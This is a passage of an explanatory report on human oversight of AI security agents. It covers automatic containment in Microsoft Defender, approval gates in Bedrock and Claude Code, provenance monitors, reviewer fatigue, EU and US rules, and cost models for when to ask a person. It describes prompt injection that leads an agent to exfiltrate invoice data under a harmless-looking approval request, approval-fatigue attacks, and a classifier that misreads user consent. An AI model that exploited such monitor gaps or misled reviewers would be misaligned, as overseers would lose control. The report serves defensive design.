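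Bengio and colleagues also recommend placing the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning. Cancelling the agent's access to its tools works even if the model would ignore an instruction to stop typed into its conversation. They describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases.

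None of these steps reconnects a machine that the agent has already isolated. The team needs to roll back the isolation, and whoever does this needs a working account and a working connection to the machine.

### Choosing a safe default

Suppose an AI agent detects a possible attack on a hospital server that holds the records nurses use to give medicines, and nobody answers its request to isolate the server. If the agent isolates the server anyway, a false alarm cuts nurses off from the records. Waiting avoids that, but it can be more dangerous if the attack is real ransomware. Microsoft warns that such an attack can encrypt an organisation's entire systems in under an hour, which could include the medication records.

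The right default therefore depends on both the machine and the suspected attack, so a single setting for the whole hospital would often be wrong. Later sections cover how to calculate when an agent should ask and what the law requires.

One compromise is to let a containment expire. Microsoft's automatic isolation of a device ends by itself after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. In *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, from the security company Check Point, an administrator can require approval for each isolation and set how long it lasts, after which the software prompts for approval again. Expiry limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices, but it can also reconnect a machine that an attacker still controls.

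Another compromise is to block only part of a machine's traffic. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, Microsoft Defender can close particular ports (the numbered channels programs use to communicate) on critical servers and leave essential functions running. In the hospital, nurses could still read the records while Defender blocked the server's other connections. This works only if somebody has already identified which connections the nurses' software needs.

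### Microsoft Defender acts first and lets people undo it

Microsoft's system for containing attacks, *automatic attack disruption*, combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and acts without asking for human approval. It can disable an account, isolate a device, or make other machines block communication with a suspect one. According to Microsoft, the system uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models.

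Microsoft sets a target of at least 99% precision for containment, so at most one in 100 containments should be wrong. This is much stricter than the 99% accuracy in the earlier example, where about 91% of the flags were false alarms. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually. The 99% figure comes from Microsoft's own production data, and an individual customer's figure may differ. The trackr.live analysis notes that Microsoft has published no overall false-positive rates for the system.

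An attack on the sales company QNET shows why Microsoft doesn't wait for approval. Microsoft reports that Defender detected malicious activity on a computer at 09:23:20. After 102 seconds it decided to isolate the computer, and it had done so by 09:25:28. The whole process took 128 seconds and required no action from an analyst. An approval request would have reached the team at about 09:25, and the attack could have continued until somebody answered. Microsoft chose this example to promote the product, so it shows what the system can do in favorable conditions rather than how it usually performs.

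Analysts see a yellow banner on the incident page, a label on each affected account or device, and a list of actions. They can release a device or re-enable an account from there, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes. The labels don't always prevent confusion. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts a case in which analysts mistook Defender's restrictions for a spreading attack and called in security leadership.

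Customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, for fairly strong reasons. The *domain controller*, the server that manages logins for a Windows network, is an obvious candidate for exemption because isolating it could lock everyone out, but its control over logins also makes it a target. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks that people carry out by hand. In more than 35%, it is the main machine from which the ransomware spreads. Partially blocking a domain controller therefore seems better than exempting it.

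Microsoft explains in its setup instructions that attack disruption still acts without approval when a device group's automation level is "semi". This can mislead administrators, because one of the "semi" levels requires approval for all remediation actions and they might reasonably expect it to delay isolation too. Only "no automated response" exempts a group from attack disruption, and that setting also affects Defender's automatic investigations.

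Microsoft says all attack disruption actions are reversible, but reversal may not be quick. A device that sends all its traffic through a VPN (an encrypted connection to the company network) can lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated. The command to release it may then never arrive, so trackr.live advises testing the release procedure in advance. Defender can also take actions outside attack disruption that have no simple reversal, and Microsoft shows no "Undo" button for those.

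The opposite problem is undoing an action by accident. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such a program could re-enable an account that Defender disabled during an attack.

Attackers may also provoke containment on purpose. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) tested this on a small network, and Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's. Capping the number of disabled accounts at five would have left 13 working. An emergency administrator account that automation couldn't disable would also have helped, by letting someone log in and reverse the damage. Microsoft, which declined to comment on the research to CSO Online, recommends exempting selected accounts and devices rather than switching the system off.

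### Amazon Bedrock and Claude Code

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS for building AI agents, gives developers two ways to let a person review an action before the agent takes it. One is *user confirmation*. If a security agent tries to disable an employee's account, for example, Bedrock pauses and sends the developer's application the name of the function and the values the agent would use. The application can show these to a user, who approves or declines the action. AWS recommends this in *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* as a safeguard against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

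AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes *return of control*, in which Bedrock sends the details of an action to the developer's application instead of carrying it out. The application could look up J. Smith, find that this is the only administrator on duty and let an analyst choose a password reset instead. The analyst can therefore change the action as well as approve or refuse it, but the developer has to build more.

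In both cases, a request that gets no response is refused unless the application acts without one. A developer could add a timer that approves the request after ten minutes, which would turn the gate into a veto window. Neither method ensures that the reviewer gets enough information to make a good decision. For example, "Disable account: J. Smith" describes the agent's action but not its effect on the company.

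Claude Code's auto mode goes further and replaces most approval requests with an AI classifier. The tool is made for programmers rather than SOCs, but its design is publicly documented in unusual detail. Actions that only read files run without review, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of files). The classifier judges everything else, including system commands and requests to outside websites.

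The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions there. As a result, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent found a name in a real search or invented it.

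When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead. Ending the process is a sensible default for a programming task, which can usually wait, but if the agent is containing an attack, it could leave the attacker free to continue.

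In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly allowed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of critical systems.

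### What an approval request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a request for approval can be accurate but misleading. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and tool are acceptable and the file name looks harmless, but the request doesn't mention that the agent copied the full invoice data into the file.

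A complete log would contain that step, but the reviewer would have to find it and see the connection. Hossain and colleagues propose a screen that shows the connection. It quotes the user's original restriction, then names the exact tool, file and recipient. One sentence explains that the attachment comes from the full invoice data and that approval would send it to the auditor, with each part linked to the recorded events behind it.

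The information comes from a separate monitor that records what the agent does, not from the agent's own account. The monitor tracks where each file comes from. If an agent reads sources $z_1, \dots, z_k$ and then writes a file $z'$, the recorded origins $\mathcal{L}$ of the new file include those of every source:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

This is cautious, because the agent may have copied nothing from some of them. A genuine summary also comes from the full invoice data, so the monitor has to consider how the agent produced the file. It then gives one of three verdicts: "violation", "allowed", or "unknown" if its records are incomplete. The "unknown" verdict is important in security because a triage agent that treats an empty search as a sign of safety is in effect reporting "allowed" when it should report "unknown".

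The team tested the monitor on 120 steps that broke the user's rules. It detected 107, missed seven and labelled six "unknown". When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacks, compared with 52 without the monitor. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. But when the monitor received only part of the activity records and blocked every "unknown" case, the agent completed only 76.7% of tasks. A SOC with gaps in its logs might have the same problem.

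In a trial, participants who used this screen approved fewer harmful requests than those who used an ordinary log, though the difference could be due to chance. A confident summary can mislead reviewers, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice when one is wrong. They suggest sending "unknown" cases to a person with a note of what is missing. That seems a better use of reviewers' time than asking them to confirm what software can already decide.

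### Keeping reviewers alert

A good approval request doesn't help if the reviewer has stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects measures to counter this, drawn from research on automation. The paper presents an argument and does not test the measures on teams that supervise AI agents.

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the real requests. Suppose a team reviews about 110 containments a day and its manager adds two false ones. After ten days, a reviewer who has caught 18 of the 20 planted errors probably catches between 68% and 99% of errors of that kind. The range is wide, but a reviewer who catches only five of the 20 clearly needs a break or more training. The gate must refuse to carry out a planted action even if the reviewer approves it. The planted errors have to resemble real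 ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

Managers can also monitor how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. If complicated requests take no longer than simple ones, reviewers are probably skimming. Disagreements may fall because the agent has improved or because reviewers have given up, and planting a known number of errors helps managers tell which. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working towards the measurements instead of reviewing well.

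Breaks and shifts limit fatigue. Rotation also helps preserve skills if analysts sometimes do the same work without AI. Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the agent's, so the agent's answer is less likely to influence them. But this takes almost as long as doing the work without the agent, so a SOC could do it only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody review an action if they benefit from its approval.

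Attackers may also try to wear reviewers down. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind warning about attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. If requests suddenly rise, the team should therefore investigate the cause, not just work through the requests faster.

### A payment server at 3 a.m.

Suppose an AI agent at an online shop detects at 03:00 that the payment server has contacted an unfamiliar outside address and tried to log in to three internal machines. The agent requests approval to isolate the server, but the on-call analyst doesn't answer, and the next analyst arrives at 07:00.

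With a plain approval gate, the server stays connected for four hours, which is more than enough time for ransomware to spread. With a plain veto window, the shop takes no payments for nearly four hours, perhaps because somebody installed a new backup program. A better design combines several mechanisms, and the security team agrees on it beforehand with the people who run the payment system:

1. At 03:00, an ordinary program repeats the searches that the agent cites. If the network records don't show the connections, the program rejects the proposal and saves it for review. This catches invented evidence, but not a wrong interpretation of real evidence.
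2. At 03:01, the program applies a partial block. The server is on the protected-asset list, so the agent can't isolate it completely. The server keeps its connections to the shop's website, the order database and the card processor, and loses the rest. The program also saves a copy of its disk and memory.
3. The program calls the on-call analyst, then a second analyst at 03:06 and the head of payments at 03:11. The head of payments may approve full isolation but not lift the partial block, because that person has an interest in keeping the shop open.
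4. At 03:16, if nobody has answered, the program looks for stronger evidence. If a separate sensor detects that files are being encrypted, the program isolates the server completely. Payments would probably fail soon anyway. Otherwise the partial block stays in place and the calls continue.

Neither block expires before a person has reviewed the case. Automatic expiry here could reconnect an attacker to the internal network at 4 a.m., though it makes sense for an office laptop. The partial block causes little enough disruption to stay in place until morning.

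Each person called receives the same request:

- Proposed action: disconnect the payment server from everything except the security tools.
- Consequence: the shop can't take card payments. It usually receives about 40 orders an hour at this time.
- Current state: a partial block has been active since 03:01, and payments still work.
- Evidence: one connection to a new outside address and login attempts on three machines, with links to the records.
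- Not checked: whether anyone planned a change to the server, because the system that lists planned changes did not respond. Nobody has examined the copy of the server's memory.
- Undo: reconnecting takes about two minutes, but lost orders may not come back.

The program looks up the consequence in the company's list of systems and their uses, so a hallucination by the agent can't change "payments stop" to "no effect on customers".

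If a new backup program caused the alarm, the shop misses one night's backup and loses no sales. If ransomware caused it, the shop may lose the server, but the block makes it much harder for the attack to reach other machines. An attacker who triggers the alarm on purpose achieves very little.

The design is weakest against someone stealing card numbers, who might send them out through a connection that remains open. If the company fears theft more than lost sales, it could choose full isolation at 03:16 even without signs of encryption. The partial block also depends on a correct list of connections. If the list omits a service that checks cards for fraud, payments stop at 03:01, so the team should test the block during a quiet hour. It should also test the calls, because an analyst's silence may mean that the message never arrived.

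## What laws and official guidance require

Most security teams can choose their own rules for when a person must approve an AI system's action. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but the requirement doesn't cover most cybersecurity tools and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US and allied agencies have published voluntary guidance for defenders.

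### The abilities an overseer must have

The Act puts most of its duties on systems that it classes as *high-risk*. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rule as it stood in July 2026. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
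- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Suppose a power station has cameras that detect intruders and lock the gates automatically. A guard would need to know that the cameras work badly in fog and what a match score of 0.8 means. The guard would also need a way to unlock a gate and to switch off the automatic locking. The supplier has to decide whether the gates stay locked when the guard switches it off. Locked gates keep an intruder out but could trap staff during a fire, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't settle which state is safe.

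The supplier must provide these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system needs less than a highly autonomous one. The supplier can build the measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to carry out, such as training. Awareness of automation bias is probably the easiest requirement to meet formally, since a supplier can put a warning in the manual. Experiments covered later test how well reviewers catch errors.

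The list does not require approval before an action. A system that acts immediately could comply if a person can actually reverse the action afterwards. Article 26 of the Act also requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An on-call analyst who can see that a containment is wrong but isn't allowed to lift it would not meet that standard.

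### Two people must confirm a face match

Article 14 requires advance approval for only one type of system, *remote biometric identification*. These systems recognise people at a distance, usually by their faces, without their active involvement. A customer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

If cameras at a stadium match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, two trained employees must separately check the match before anyone turns the visitor away. As with any two-person approval, the second reviewer helps most if the two judge independently. But both will probably compare the same two photographs, so a close resemblance could easily mislead them both.

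The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can have very serious consequences for the person. The category also excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a door that compares an employee's face with the photo on their badge needs no second reviewer.

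### Which security systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an outside assessment, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses most relevant to security are remote biometric identification and use as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity.

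The Act's preamble states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies this to several examples:

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It prevents physical damage and injury |
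| Robots that patrol a heating plant | No | They only detect problems and can't intervene |
| Software that looks for intruders in an electricity grid's networks | No | It serves only cybersecurity and is separate from the grid's physical controls |
| Software that warns grid operators of a likely outage | No | It is a precaution, and the operators decide what to do |

The distinction depends on physical harm. An AI system that detects a burglar at the fence of a power station is high-risk, but one that detects a hacker in the station's network is not, even though the hacker might do more damage. An agent that triages alerts for a bank or an online shop would normally not be high-risk either.

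The Act is less clear about agents that can also take action. The cybersecurity system in the Commission's example alerts staff and operates separately from the grid's controls. An agent that could disconnect a controller in a substation might cut off the electricity in response to a hallucinated attack. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component partly by whether its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The agent might meet that part of the definition, but its supplier could argue that it serves only cybersecurity. A grid operator would be wise not to rely on that argument.

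Two of the Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. It lists software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. By that reasoning, having a human reviewer can exempt a system from the duty to make human review effective. This fits badly with Article 14, which mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations.

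These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and apparently had not adopted a final version by December.

### When the duties apply

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates:

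| System | New date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment kept the Act's original deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that are already on the market and intended for public authorities. Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a company that starts selling a perimeter camera system in November 2027 could still sell identical units to private operators in 2031 without meeting Article 14. Replacing the AI model inside the system might well count as a significant change, so the exemption probably helps companies less if they update their models often.

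One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A supplier that follows an official *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Suppliers therefore have no official standard yet for what makes oversight "effective".

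Article 4 already applies to ordinary security teams, because it covers providers and users of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It concerns *AI literacy*, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff had enough of this knowledge. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. A SOC could probably comply by giving analysts a course on hallucinations, even if they still approved every request afterwards.

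### Guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is voluntary joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies in seven countries. *Operational technology* (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals.

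The guidance on operational technology (OT) says that, because of hallucinations, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". It also says operators should limit the active control that any AI has over equipment "without a human in the loop". The agencies warn that problems can escalate before an operator notices them, so they recommend setting points at which the system calls in a person, for example when it reaches a safety threshold or its output conflicts with another sensor's reading.

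CISA and its partners recommend "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. Suppose an AI model at a waterworks adjusts a pump to keep the pressure steady. If a separate sensor shows a pressure outside the agreed range, the system stops making changes and calls an operator. If the model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, an ordinary controller takes over, or the operator runs the pump by hand. The guidance also recommends maintaining staff's manual skills so that they can still take over, and training them to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses.

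Some of the advice reduces the need for a human to intervene. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access. A model that receives only a copy of the pressure readings can recommend a dangerous setting but can't apply it. The agencies also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, because of the base-rate problem described earlier.

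"Safety" in this guidance always means physical safety, so the warning about language models doesn't rule out using one to triage alerts on a waterworks' office network. The guidance lists threat detection as a possible use of AI on business networks. But if the same model could isolate the computer that controls the pump, its security decisions could affect physical safety, and the warning should apply.

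CISA and its partners say that human oversight helps detect and correct AI errors, but they don't estimate how many errors it catches. They also list the risks that operators may rely too much on AI and be distracted by false alarms, so they evidently don't assume that oversight will work just because it is in place.

### Guidance on agents and AI in cyber defence

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released separate guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agentic AI systems as able to plan, decide and act without human intervention, so this guidance is more relevant to a SOC agent than the industrial guidance.

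According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise starting with low-risk tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. For example, a SOC could let an agent sort spam reports before letting it disable accounts.

The guidance's main recommendation, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TinyFish takes this to mean that organisations should design for recovery rather than correctness. That works when an agent isolates a system by mistake, but much less well when it wrongly dismisses an alert, which is hard to undo. Triage agents therefore still have to be right most of the time.

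NIST is preparing a *Cyber AI Profile* to help organisations manage AI within their existing security programmes. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. NIST accepted comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. In August, its page for the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) still listed the profile as a draft.

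According to a summary in the National Law Review, the draft emphasises human oversight of "AI-mediated actions". The practical steps the summary draws from the draft include "human-in-the-loop controls" for AI-assisted tools and new response plans for attacks that AI has made faster. These two steps can conflict, because a faster attack leaves less time for a person to approve the response.

### Military rules

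The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so "appropriate" judgment does not require approval of each target. Many of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

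A commander could therefore exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. The directive also requires realistic testing, training for operators, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it should end the attack or request further instructions. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't govern an agent that defends a military network.

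After US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment that covers only that decision, and it includes no procedure for either country to verify the other's compliance.

### Presence, power to stop and proof

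These texts differ in what they require of the person:

| Text | Must a person be involved before the system acts? | Must a person be able to stop it? | Must anyone measure how many errors people catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in general | No | Yes | Not specified, though oversight must be effective |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people must confirm a match, with exceptions | Yes | Not specified, though the two must be competent and trained |
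| CISA and partners, industrial systems (voluntary) | Recommended for active control | Recommended, with a fallback | No, but staff should learn to check outputs |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not for each target | Yes, through clear procedures | No catch rate set, though it requires tests and training |
| US–China statement of 2024 | Yes, for the use of nuclear weapons | Not addressed | No |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A power station could give its guards a manual, a training course and a working stop button, and the guards might still accept nearly every wrong match. The rules don't show whether the measures governments require are effective.

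The word "effectively" in Article 14 could be read more strictly, with a standards body or a court requiring suppliers to demonstrate effective oversight with results. A supplier could use the planted errors described earlier and report how many of them typical operators catch under a normal workload. Customers would have to repeat the test with their own staff, because a guard who watches one gate may catch many more errors than one who watches twelve.

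## Models of when to ask a person

The rules on human oversight mostly leave organisations to decide which actions need a person's approval. An organisation can estimate the average loss from acting at once and compare it with the average loss from asking first. The comparison also gives a minimum standard for the reviewer, because asking leads to a greater loss than acting at once if the reviewer misses too many errors.

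### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Suppose an AI system wants to isolate a server because of an alert that has a probability $p = 0.9$ of being real. Isolating the server by mistake costs $W = 1{,}000$, in any unit the organisation likes. If the system acts at once, it makes this mistake in 10% of such cases, so the average cost is

$$C_{\text{act}} = (1-p)\,W = 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$$

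If the system asks first, a real attack continues while the request waits. Let $d = 50$ be the average loss from this delay when the attack is real, which makes the expected loss $0.9 \times 50 = 45$. The reviewer catches a share $r$ of the wrong isolations and lets the others through:

$$C_{\text{ask}} = p\,d + (1-p)\,W\,(1-r) = 45 + 100\,(1-r)$$

Asking is cheaper only if

$$r > \frac{p\,d}{(1-p)\,W} = 0.45$$

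A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lowers the cost to 65. One who catches 30% raises it to 115, so the organisation would do better without that reviewer. Asking also takes the analyst's time, which slightly raises the share of mistakes a reviewer must catch to be worth asking.

The result depends heavily on how certain the alert is. The table keeps the other numbers the same:

| Probability that the alert is real | Cost of acting at once | Expected loss from delay | Share of mistakes the reviewer must catch |
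|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 910 | 4.5 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 99% | 10 | 49.5 | Asking never pays |

The first row matches the base-rate example, in which only 9% of a 99% accurate system's flags were real. At that rate, almost any reviewer is worth asking. When 99% of flags are real, even a perfect reviewer could prevent a loss of only 10, which is less than the loss from the delay.

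This rule needs an accurate probability, and a model's stated confidence often isn't accurate. If a system reports 90% but only 60% of such alerts are real, acting at once costs 400 on average, not 100, and a reviewer needs to catch only 7.5% of the mistakes to be worth asking. An overconfident system that applies the rule to its own confidence will skip the reviewer in some cases when it should ask. A SOC can avoid this by replacing the stated confidence with the share of similar past alerts that turned out to be real.

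### Reviewers who reject correct actions

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct isolation. Real reviewers sometimes will, and the attack then continues. If a reviewer rejects a share $f$ of correct actions, and each such rejection adds a loss of $M$, asking costs

$$C_{\text{ask}} = p\,d + (1-p)\,W\,(1-r) + p\,f\,M$$

When most proposals are correct, even a small tendency to reject correct ones adds a lot to the average cost. If $M = 2{,}000$, a reviewer who rejects 2% of correct isolations adds 36 to that cost and must catch 81% of the mistakes, instead of 45%, for asking to match acting. At 5%, the added cost is 90, and asking is worse than acting even if the reviewer catches every mistake.

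A high catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is good, because someone who refuses every request catches every mistake but also blocks every correct containment. Organisations need to measure both the catch rate and how often reviewers block correct containments. Most of the experiments in the next section make it possible to examine at least the catch rate.

Acting at once and reviewing afterwards can cost less than asking first. Suppose an analyst checks the isolation after half an hour, by which time a mistaken isolation has cost 150 of the 1,000 it would eventually cost. If the analyst catches 80% of the mistakes, the average cost is $0.1 \times (0.8 \times 150 + 0.2 \times 1{,}000) = 32$, about half the 65 for approval beforehand. This works because an analyst can reverse an isolation. Wiping a disk does all its harm immediately, so a later review would prevent none of it.

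### How fast attackers move

The loss from delay depends on what an attacker can do before the person answers. The usual measure is *breakout time*, the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for 2025, and its competitor ReliaQuest (2026) reports an average of 34 minutes. CrowdStrike also describes a case in which the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

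Data theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to theft "in the fastest cases". SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* explains that the fastest cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier.

These figures are for 2025, and attackers have since made more use of AI agents. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive's estimate that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for people. In July 2026, an agent completed a whole attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike is dropping breakout time as its main measure because its president sees "no gap left to measure".

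At least for now, attacks often leave enough time to ask a person. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an intrusion in which agents did weeks of work in just under ten hours. That is very fast, but a person would still have time to answer a request if an alert came early. Many intruders don't hurry. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in cases investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and the median spy for 122 days. After that long, waiting another ten minutes for approval makes little difference.

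An analyst may not know which kind of attack an alert belongs to. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another using the access for ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Analysts therefore no longer have most of a working day to ask somebody about a minor malware alert.

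### How fast people respond

Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, asked security staff how long their organisations usually take to get from detecting a threat to scoping or containing it:

| Usual response time | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Seconds | 3% |
| Minutes | 40% |
| Hours | 38% |
| Within a day | 8% |
| Several days | 5% |
| Unsure | 6% |

Only 13% reported fully automated responses in one survey. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), a survey by the security training organisation SANS Institute, found that 55% of organisations contain attacks on user accounts within 24 hours. Both surveys rely on what staff remember or believe about their own teams.

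ReliaQuest reports a starker difference, with containment taking four minutes with automation and 16 hours without it. The company sells the automation, and in its announcement it describes the 16 hours as a maximum in one place and an average in another. A year earlier, it reported 6.3 hours for manual containment. Manual work seems unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the mix of customers or incidents probably changed.

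An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation that reports software flaws, shows how much slower people can be than an AI attacker. On 21 September 2026, an AI agent used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of the institute's ticketing system within seconds, according to *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026). Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Nearly all of that time came after detection, although a company with staff on duty should be much faster than volunteers who had to gather in person.

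None of these figures measures the wait for approval alone. Badlani and Bansal use the term *decision latency* for all the time between the alert and an authorised action, including the search for context and the discussion about whom to ask. An AI agent can shorten the search to seconds, and the wait for a person then makes up most of the remaining time.

### When approval comes too late

Let $F(t)$ be the chance that the attacker reaches another machine within $t$ minutes of the request, and $L$ the extra damage if that happens. The average loss from delay in a real attack is then $d = L \times F(t)$. The 50 in the example could come from extra damage of 500 and a 10% chance that the attacker moves before the reviewer answers.

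Even a perfect reviewer can save only the cost of wrong actions. Approval therefore comes too late, in the sense that acting at once would have been better, when

$$p\,L\,F(t) > (1-p)\,W$$

With these numbers, that happens once the chance exceeds 22%. How many minutes this takes depends on how breakout times vary, and an average alone doesn't reveal that. As a rough illustration, suppose the attacker is equally likely to move in any minute, with an average of 29 minutes. Then $F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/29}$, and the result for the 90% alert is:

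| Wait for an answer | Chance that the attacker has moved | Expected loss from delay | Share of mistakes the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 15 | 15% |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 44 | 44% |
| 7 minutes | 21% | 97 | 97% |
| 10 minutes | 29% | 131 | Asking never pays |
| 1 hour | 87% | 393 | Asking never pays |

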